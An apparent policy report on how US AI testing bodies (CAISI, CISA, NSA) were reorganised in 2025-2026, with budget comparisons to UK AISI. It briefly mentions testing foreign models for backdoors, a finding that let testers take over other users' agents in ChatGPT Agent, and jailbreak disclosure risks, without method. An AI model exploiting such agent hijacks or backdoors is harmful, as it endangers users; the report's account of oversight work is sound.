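A testing team can produce less without losing staff or money. A government can reorganise a team by changing its task, its head, who it reports to or where it may publish, while leaving its budget alone. The US centre is a good case because its appropriation has stayed at $10 million a year. Since January 2025 it has had a new mandate, two new names, at least three new heads and a new reporting line to the White House, and officials have told it to stop publishing assessments of models.

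### How a reorganisation affects testing

A new task takes staff time away from existing work. While an engineer spends a month writing test questions about Chinese censorship, they are not writing questions about toxins, and the older tests go out of date.

When the centre's head or the head's superior changes, it tends to take longer to sign agreements with developers, choose which models to test and approve reports. Like slow legal work, these delays leave testers less time to use their early access.

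Staff may also leave because they dislike the new task or doubt that their jobs will last. Before a company hands over an unreleased model, its lawyers want to know which office will hold it and who will see the results, and they may delay the handover if either seems likely to change.

A reorganisation can also help. A better-connected superior may settle issues much faster, and having fewer tasks lets a small team do each one properly.

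### The mandate of June 2025

The Biden administration gave the AI Safety Institute a broad mandate when it announced the institute in November 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the testing but changed much of the rest of the U.S. Department of Commerce's list of tasks for the institute.

| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, especially evaluation of the most advanced models | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
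| Risks | Emerging risks and known impacts of AI | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing | Security guidelines and voluntary industry standards |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No mention |
| Foreign models | No mention | Assess adversaries' systems, including backdoors and foreign influence |
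| Work abroad | Cooperate with similar institutes in allied countries | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and seek US dominance of AI standards |

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised to hold AI systems to national security standards but also said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* gave the view of the advocacy group ARI, which welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Both views fit the table, because the centre still had to test models for dangerous abilities but lost the wider safety work around that task and gained a role in competition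 with China.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published the next month, added detail and several new jobs. It asked the centre to:

- evaluate frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers and with agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks
- look for backdoors and other weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems that American businesses and infrastructure might use
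- check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate
- build national security tests, keep them up to date and recruit leading researchers
- help other agencies to evaluate AI for their own purposes, and bring them together with researchers at least twice a year
- support a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, led by the defence research agency DARPA, and a hackathon to find flaws in them
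- help with standards for responding to AI incidents, with a proposed centre for sharing information about AI threats, and with protecting AI companies from theft

The institute's main published reports in 2024 covered American models, while all the centre's main reports since June 2025 have covered Chinese ones. The questions about Chinese political narratives match a request in the Action Plan almost exactly.

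The new mandate probably explains much of this change, but perhaps not all of it. DeepSeek's R1 attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, five months before Lutnick's statement, and an American testing team would have wanted to examine it under any mandate. The centre never published most of its evaluations, probably including many of American models, so its published reports are a poor guide to how staff divide their time. It is reasonable to infer that the new tasks displaced particular safety work, but nobody has published figures on how many people moved between subjects.

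### Four heads since 2024

| Head | In post | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left soon after the change of administration |
| Collin Burns | A few days in April 2026 | Accounts differ |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | The Commerce Department called the appointment temporary |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Still in post |

EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* dates Kelly's appointment as the institute's first director to February 2024. She left before the dismissals at NIST and four months before Lutnick announced the new mandate, so the institute had no permanent director to defend it when both were under discussion. Other officials ran the centre for the 14 months between her departure and the choice of Burns, and completed the first DeepSeek evaluation during that period. This suggests that a technical team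 can work for a while without a well-known director.

Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the Commerce Department's account of his removal on 23 April. In that account, the department chose Fall while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. The Washington Post, as summarised by MeriTalk, reported instead that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also wrote that the White House intervened, and attributed the decision partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic.

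The Post's explanation is plausible because the administration had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Both accounts could also be partly true, since the department might have picked Fall because the White House objected to Burns.

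The removal had no visible effect on the centre's output in the following weeks. The centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May and announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. But staff must have done most of the work for both before Burns arrived, so neither is a good test of the damage. The removal is more likely to have harmed recruitment. Anyone at Anthropic who considered a temporary job at the centre after April had reason to fear that their employer would count against them. No figures show whether people withdrew or decided not to apply.

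Fall was already at the Commerce Department, advising the deputy secretary. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, describes a career in managing research that included directing the Energy Department's Office of Science and spending three years as a vice-president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. This background would have helped him deal with other agencies, though he had less direct experience of frontier models than Burns.

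The department confirmed his resignation on 20 July. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) cites an official who said that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. If so, the department was planning for a successor before the news broke. Axios nonetheless called the departure abrupt, and the department had nobody ready to take over.

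Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University according to NIST (2026), had been NIST's director for three weeks when he also became acting head of the centre. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, the AP story carried by ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent leader, and the government had announced no appointment by early December.

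The centre released one assessment three days before Fall's resignation and another three days after it, so work that was nearly finished went ahead. The effects of a long vacancy are harder to document. Raman has to divide his time between the centre and an agency with thousands of employees, and an acting head may prefer to leave hiring plans or new research to a successor. None of the centre's teams was recruiting at the end of September. This could be because of the vacancy, or simply because the fiscal year was ending and Congress had not provided the increase the administration had asked for.

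### The removed web page and the halt to publication

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and gave no explanation, according to Transformer. The agreements seem to have survived, because the same article cites two sources who said testing was continuing as before. The removal probably made it harder for other developers, researchers and members of Congress to find out what the companies had agreed to, but there is no evidence that it changed any test.

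On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, the pause was to last while the government carried out the president's 2 June executive order, which gave other agencies the lead on cyber testing. The centre could still evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

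The reported reason for the pause was officials' growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Public reports can make such misuse easier. If government testers announce that one model is much better than its rivals at explaining how to grow a pathogen, criminals learn which model to try. Describing a working jailbreak is also dangerous until the developer has fixed the vulnerability.

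This is a good reason to withhold details but a weaker reason to withhold whole reports. Testers can publish a score without the questions, or describe a flaw after the developer has repaired it. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Some disclosure is therefore evidently compatible with selling the product safely.

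Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter published by his office. He agreed that the government had to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". This would still allow the centre to keep dangerous details secret, so his objection was to a general halt on publication.

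Six weeks after the Journal's story, the centre was publishing again, including results on cyberattacks, one of the subjects that had worried officials. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, according to CAISI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. The two institutes used ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a complete working attack.

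Both models came from Chinese companies. The officials have not said whether they lifted the pause, limited it to American models or approved two exceptions. An exception for Chinese models would fit the Action Plan, which asked for publication in that area. It would also avoid embarrassing American companies. Security could be the motive here too, because a report on an unreleased American model may draw on confidential information from its developer.

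AP's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too sweeping for 2026 as a whole, but it may be right about model assessments since late July. In late November, the centre's NIST web page still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news item and omitted the later one on Kimi K3, so the page isn't a complete record. The centre has continued to issue guidance, including the November draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks.

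The halt initially deprived the public of less information than headlines suggested. The centre's last full report on an American model, OpenAI's o1, dates from December 2024, a year and a half before the instruction. But the loss could grow, because NIST plans to publish more reports in fiscal 2027, and a continuing ban on reports about American models would restrict these to foreign models.

The original reason for a temporary pause may also have expired when the administration completed its voluntary testing framework in August, unless other parts of the executive order took longer. Outsiders cannot easily check this. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but Cairncross's office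 then declined to hand over key documents.

### Another name and a new task force

The second renaming, from CAISI to CAISSI, changed little beyond terminology. By 30 September, the day after the president's order, NIST had also updated its general AI page, now called *Super intelligence*.

In one other change to its list of tasks, the centre no longer names NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as its partner in work on standards. Lutnick's version named the laboratory twice, but the current page refers only to "NIST staff". This might just be an edit, or it might mean that the centre now works less closely with the laboratory, which has lost about a quarter of its people. No report links the centre's new name itself to a change in testing. The name's known drawback is that readers have to look for the centre's work under three names.

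The Super Intelligence Force could matter more. Trump announced it on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and three other officials to lead it. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), it has no statutory authority, so it depends on the president's backing and on powers its members already hold.

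The Force's job is to implement a voluntary accord between the White House and six frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, adds that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. This organisation would overlap with the centre, which already helps industry write voluntary standards. It might use the centre's tests, since companies that police themselves still need a credible way to measure their models. It might equally write its own tests, which would give companies fewer reasons to cooperate with the centre.

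In 2026 a developer could have been given three different answers about who in the government was responsible for testing AI. In May companies signed agreements with the centre. In June the president gave the lead on cyber testing to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and in October he put the Force in charge of the accord. The centre's remit described it throughout as industry's "primary point of contact". There is documented disagreement inside the government about who should do what, but no public example of a developer delaying or withholding a model for this reason.

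### The line to the White House

The White House was involved in running the centre well before the autumn. According to The Information, whose report Reuters summarised on 12 October, Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. They were Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd addressed his June letter to them and only copied in Lutnick, so he apparently believed that they would decide what the centre could publish.

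The October report said that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration decides its AI policy. On 8 November AP reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Neither report establishes whether the three officials have moved.

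On paper, the centre still belongs to NIST and Raman is still its acting head. Some contact with the White House is normal, since the centre's remit has included coordination with Kratsios's office since June 2025. Coordination involves sharing plans and results, but someone who reports to an office also expects to take instructions from it. If the reporting is informal, Congress and the courts may find it hard to establish who gave those instructions.

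Critics told AP that the arrangement could politicise judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work. The danger is greatest when a finding is inconvenient, such as a serious flaw discovered a week before a model's release, when the company's chief executive has influence with the president. At NIST, the testers' superior is a scientist whose agency depends on a reputation for accurate measurement, whereas a superior in the White House may have helped to negotiate the company's agreement with the government.

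The old arrangement gave only limited protection from political pressure, though. NIST answers to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee who serves at the president's pleasure. The centre never had legal independence, so the critics are objecting to the loss of a layer of people who might resist that pressure.

Supporters of the change argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is fairly strong, because good test results achieve little if decision-makers never see them, and Transformer judged in July that the centre had been only marginally involved in the administration's biggest decisions about frontier models. Closeness to political leaders need not stop a testing team from publishing. UK AISI still publishes, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

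The case that the new reporting line will bring the centre more money is weaker so far. The administration requested $27 million before the new reporting line became public, and Congress has provided no extra money since. Some members of Congress may become less willing to fund the centre if they regard it as an arm of the White House, particularly after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

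The clearest documented effect of White House involvement on the centre's work is the June halt to publication, which Cairncross helped to order. This supports the critics' case, because officials close to the president restricted what the public could learn. However, no public evidence shows that anyone has changed a test result or told staff to ignore a risk. Better access to decision-makers is also only an inference so far, since neither AP nor Reuters describes a decision that the centre has influenced since the change.

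### Why the centre is so easy to reorganise

Lutnick could rewrite the centre's mandate in a press statement because no law sets out what it has to do. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the pending House bill, would write its present role into law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the bill's extra funding the centre could do "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Transformer added that a stable legal basis might also help attract talented staff. If the bill passed, a later secretary could still neglect the tasks it assigned to the centre but could no longer abolish them by announcement.

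Some lawmakers want to move the centre as well. The bill calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST for another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within it. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would take the centre out of NIST and have it license and oversee private auditors of AI models. Others have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. They argue that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with warning the public about a profitable product. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

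If the centre moved, it would need new lawyers, contracts, computer systems and security approvals before the move brought any benefit, and it would be further from NIST's measurement scientists. The Departments of Energy and War also have their own interests in AI because they buy and use the models that the centre would test.

Neither bill would solve every problem described here, because a law that lists the centre's tasks does not by itself keep a director in post or stop the White House from giving informal instructions. Congress could deal with the June halt more directly by requiring the centre to publish its main findings, with an exception for dangerous details. If the House bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

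## Cuts at CISA and the larger role of the NSA

The US centre can measure how well a model attacks computers in a test environment. CISA and the NSA also have to judge what that ability means for real networks and help defend them. If a model writes a working attack on a program that hospitals use, a tester records a success, but CISA needs to know how many hospitals run that version, whether an outsider can reach it over the internet and whether a fix exists. It then has to warn the hospitals, and it may order federal agencies to install the fix. The NSA can add what it knows about how foreign intelligence services break into such systems. Contacts at organisations such as water companies can matter as much for this work as skill with language models.

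CISA and the NSA both lost staff in 2025. In 2026, the president gave the NSA the most influential role in testing AI models for hacking ability, while CISA struggled to get access to the model that had caused the most alarm.

### CISA's staff and budget

CISA has lost about a third of its employees since January 2025.

| Date | Employees |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3,300 to 3,400 |
| May 2025 | 2,540 |
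| Early 2026 | 2,389 |
| June 2026 | about 2,200 |
| Target | 2,800 |

The target, the June figure and the higher starting figure come from Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, in CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels* (2026). The other figures come from a congressional hearing that MeriTalk covered. Most of the loss had happened by the start of June 2025. Geller (2025), in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*, put it at roughly 1,000 people by then, which is more than the table implies. The difference may be staff on paid leave under deferred resignation.

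The cuts had little to do with AI. In April 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) described a plan to remove about 1,300 people and linked it to White House anger at what it saw as CISA's part in suppressing conservative views. According to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security as a whole shrank by only about 1 per cent between December 2024 and January 2026, so CISA fared much worse than its parent department.

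CISA's budget was a little under $3 billion a year before the cuts. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed cutting as much as $707 million and 766 full-time posts, or about a quarter of the staff, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). That implies about 3,060 budgeted posts, many more than CISA has filled. The cut would leave about 2,300, close to the number of people it employed in the first half of 2026, so it would mainly make the earlier losses permanent rather than cause new dismissals.

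The proposed cut would also rule out Mullin's figure of 2,800. The administration was planning to hire while it asked Congress for fewer posts. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, announced more than 300 vacancies in March. Mullin told Congress in June that rebuilding would take about 12 months, and perhaps longer, from the confirmation of a new director. The cut was still a proposal at the end of November because the annual spending bills were unfinished.

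### What stopped or slowed

Cybersecurity Dive reported that by January 2026 at least 998 CISA employees had resigned, been laid off or moved elsewhere, 65 of them through forced reassignments. The administration had also closed offices that managed partnerships with states, businesses and foreign allies, ended a major framework for collaboration, and withdrawn funding from a cybersecurity group that serves state and local governments.

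Some of the people who left were hard to replace. They included David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warns organisations about ransomware, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said most were senior career officials (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts*, 2026).

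CISA's partners say contact with the agency has become slower and more confused. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat information with, and that CISA's employees seemed less free to work with them. State officials told CyberScoop that the budget cuts had made their jobs harder. A funding lapse at the Department of Homeland Security made things worse for a time in early 2026, when only about 40 per cent of CISA's staff could work.

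CISA's leaders have described the agency's situation differently. In mid-2025, then acting director Bridget Bean told Federal News Network (*CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships*, 2025) that the agency was "doubling down" on its legal mission. Her successor, Madhu Gottumukkala, said in January 2026 that "we have the staff that we need". In April, Andersen called the agency's resources "more limited than I would like".

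The closures and departures are well documented, but their effect on security is not. On 20 August House Democrats asked GAO to investigate, and acknowledged in their letter that "little is known" about what the cuts did to CISA's programmes (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026)). A count of late warnings or unanswered requests for help would be better evidence than either side has offered. Some experts also doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure before the cuts.

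Little of the work CISA lost involved AI. The clearest AI loss was the chief AI officer, who left in 2025 and had no replacement by May 2026. The other losses still affect CISA's response to AI, because warnings about flaws found by AI models reach hospitals and small utilities through the same regional offices and contacts as warnings about any other flaw.

### CISA's late access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access so that they could look for flaws in their own systems first. CISA was not one of them, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. The NSA was already using Mythos, and the US centre was reportedly testing it.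 CISA received full access in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

A shortage of staff is one possible explanation for the delay. Somebody has to ask for access, agree terms and prepare secure computers, and CISA had neither a chief AI officer nor a permanent director. Axios reported that it was unclear whether the turmoil at the agency had played any part. But headcount alone cannot explain the delay, because the far smaller US centre had the model in April, and CISA got it in June with fewer employees than it had at the start of the year.

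Procurement rules explain even less. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and moved in February to make its suppliers drop the company. The label applied directly to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, but Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the agency used Mythos anyway. The label may still have made lawyers at civilian agencies more cautious.

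The evidence for a policy explanation is stronger. The White House was negotiating with Anthropic over federal use of the model in mid-April, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those seeking wider access for civilian agencies. CISA therefore depended on talks that others were leading. Andersen joined the early calls about Mythos but had little influence, and one industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". Even when access came, Cairncross's office had not set clear rules for using the model. Anthropic also chose the first recipients, and neither it nor CISA has explained why CISA was left out. Most likely, CISA had to wait for decisions by the White House and Anthropic, and its weakened leadership made it easier to overlook.

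CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which runs security assessments and simulated attacks across the government, is now scanning federal code with the Mythos model and has found many flaws, according to a Reuters report that Paubox relayed. The sources did not say how serious the flaws were. If the team had had access in April, it could have begun finding them about two months earlier, although there is no public evidence that anyone exploited one in the meantime.

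Better-staffed agencies can also lose access to AI models. In June, parts of the NSA, reportedly including its red teams, lost access to Anthropic's models when the administration restricted their export, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

According to Tom's Hardware, the president signed the order on 2 June after abandoning a draft in May that would have given the government 90 days of early access. The final version allows up to 30 days. The period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that the developer and the government choose together for early use. Public release may come later, which would leave more time for repairs.

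The order tells the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and use it to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would presumably fall below that threshold.

| Agency | Testing models (due 1 August) | Defending networks (due 2 July) |
|---|---|---|
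| Treasury | Helps to build the benchmarks and design the voluntary framework | Leads a clearing house for software flaws |
| NSA | Does the same, and its director decides which models are covered | Advises on the clearing house |
| CISA | Does the same, and advises the NSA's director on each decision | Issues binding directives to civilian agencies, expands AI-based defences, helps small operators to get tools and advises on the clearing house |

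CISA is supposed to help small operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. This is an ambitious task because the agency had been waiting for such a model itself.

The benchmarking is compulsory for the agencies, which is why Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that there was "no opting-out of the NSA oversight". However, the text does not require developers to hand over their models. The NSA could still test a product after its release, or use one it had bought.

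The order provided no funding, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had made no specific request for clearing-house funds in fiscal 2027. It also names three ways the voluntary system could miss a danger: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short.

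### How far the government has carried it out

The White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline but would not describe its contents (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August. Others would not see it, and nobody outside the process knew who the trusted partners were or whether they could include foreign governments (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). Smaller AI companies complained, and Nolan (2026) reported critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit produced 132 pages of government records in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

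On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". He did not say whether any developer had yet supplied an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The White House had told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models. This exclusion leaves a large gap, because the best Chinese models are open-weight and attackers can run them without a company monitoring their use.

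By December the NSA was evidently reviewing unreleased models. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the agency examined them more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, companies now find it hard to refuse a process that is voluntary on paper. But he does not name the models or say what officials did to stop them, so it is unclear whether officials gave orders or made strong requests.

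### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearing house, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). According to the launch statement, the clearing house had already begun to take in reports of flaws and would use "existing authorities and resources" (White House, 2026). Its job is to receive reports, stop several organisations from scanning the same software, check which flaws are real, and get the most dangerous ones repaired first.

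The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. This formally reduced CISA's role, since identifying flaws and warning about them had been a central part of its work, but the Treasury still relies on the agency. In August the two launched software to screen and organise vulnerability reports, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The software works inside CISA's existing platform for coordinating repairs, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

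CISA's staff losses could matter a good deal because AI models can report flaws much faster than people can check them. If 1,000 reports arrive in a week and an analyst needs half an hour to decide whether each one is real and urgent, checking them takes 500 hours, or a week's work for 12 or 13 people. If a filtering program correctly discards four-fifths of the reports, two or three people can check the rest. Somebody still has to persuade the maker of the flawed software to write a fix, and thousands of organisations to install it. The government has published no count of the flaws Gold Eagle has received or helped to fix, so its launch does not yet show that security has improved.

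### What classified testing gains and loses

The argument for giving the NSA a larger role is that its staff break into foreign networks and defend American ones, so they can judge whether a model's attack would work against a well-protected target. They also have secure buildings and computers for trying such attacks, and secrecy keeps the test questions out of developers' training data. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access, though he wanted the Commerce Department to keep a role too (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026).

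A dispute over encryption in 2026 is the best public example of this expertise in use. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The matter stayed secret for months. In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption and gave them instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic then said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

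Few civilian testers could have judged how close the companies were to breaking a code, but the US centre's staff did find a way to take over other users' agents in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. VandeHei's claim that the NSA is the only federal agency able to red-team top models is therefore too strong.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot find mistakes. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that a hidden process does not help others understand why a model failed. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would keep the tests classified but let research centres that already work for the Pentagon, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The extra review would take time and money, but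 it would answer Liu's objection that nobody outside the NSA can catch its errors.

Civilian users also learn less. A hospital's security manager cannot read a classified assessment, and the order provides for sharing results with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", not with hospitals. CISA would have to turn the findings into plain warnings, which takes staff with security clearances and industry contacts. In June officials had also told the US centre to pause its public reports, so the main unclassified source published no reports for some weeks.

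The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it uses these models itself. According to a New York Times report that Defense One summarised, it has been trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that might exploit a flaw has a reason to keep it secret, whereas CISA and the people who use the software want it repaired. This is a good argument for giving CISA a real say in what happens to the results, but the order only lets it advise on which models are covered.

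### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA set up its Artificial Intelligence Security Center in 2023 to bring together its work on AI security. The centre was meant to understand threats to AI and help secure the systems used by the military and its suppliers, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, the NSA's director is also to work with companies through the centre on protecting data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing.

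No public figures exist for the AI Security Center's staff, budget or losses. The size of the NSA's workforce is classified, though a 2024 document on a Maryland state website put it at around 39,000 civilian and military employees. The agency shed about 2,000 people in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). That is nearly as many as CISA now employs, but only about 5 per cent of the NSA. The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles* reported that the order to cut 8 per cent of civilian staff covered a workforce that includes offensive and defensive cyber specialists. Some of those who left may therefore have had skills that AI testing needs.

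The administration dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and an acting head ran the agency for the rest of the year. Nextgov/FCW reported low morale and gaps in senior posts, but the NSA still got Mythos before CISA did.

The NSA gets part of its AI expertise from outside. About six Anthropic engineers were working there in June 2026 to help it use Mythos, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May officials were also completing a classified contract to preserve the agency's access to Anthropic's products. Although the NSA has far more people and money than the US centre, it therefore depends on the goodwill and staff of a company whose models it is supposed to judge.

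## How the British and European teams compare

Britain's civilian testing team is several times the size of the US centre, but it cannot make developers cooperate. The European Union's office can require cooperation, but it has far fewer technical staff for testing.

### UK AISI's budget and the two ratios

UK AISI says it gets £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. The page giving these figures is undated, but it lists Adam Beaumont as interim director, so it dates from between September 2025, when he took the post, and early September 2026, by which time Henry de Zoete was director. UK AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024, so the number has roughly tripled.

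The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams but doesn't give their size. Its total staff must therefore be larger than the "roughly 100 employees" that the New York Times reported in May 2026, in an article Malaysia's The Star republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

AP, in the story carried by ABC News, put the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer wrote that UK AISI has "almost six times the funding". The ratios differ because AP counted only the US centre's yearly appropriation, while Transformer also counted half of the centre's two-year loan. In October 2026 £120 million was worth $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so £66 million was about $89 million.

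| US money counted | Amount | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation only | $10 million | 8.9 |
| Appropriation and half of the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 3.3 |

Transformer's ratio is better for fiscal 2026, but AP's is closer for the start of fiscal 2027, now that the loan period has ended.

The New York Times also reported that £360 million of government money backs the institute. That would last almost five and a half years at £66 million a year, and UK AISI was less than three years old at the time, so the sum presumably includes money for later years. Dividing it by the US centre's $10 million a year gives a ratio of 48 to one, but this is meaningless because it compares several years' funding with one year's.

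On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It did not say how many years the money would cover. Spread evenly over three years, the money would raise the annual budget to £106 million, and over four years to £96 million.

### What the British government did differently

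Britain started hiring sooner. The UK AI Security Institute's first listed announcement, dated 7 September 2023, reports on the team's first 11 weeks, during which it recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge. By February 2024 it had hired 23 more researchers and begun pre-deployment testing. The US institute got its first appropriation a month later.

UK AISI is larger than its US counterpart because it can afford many more staff, not because it pays higher salaries. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to the New York Times, while the ordinary US federal ceiling is $197,200. Many of the British staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, so both governments rely on people who will take a large pay cut.

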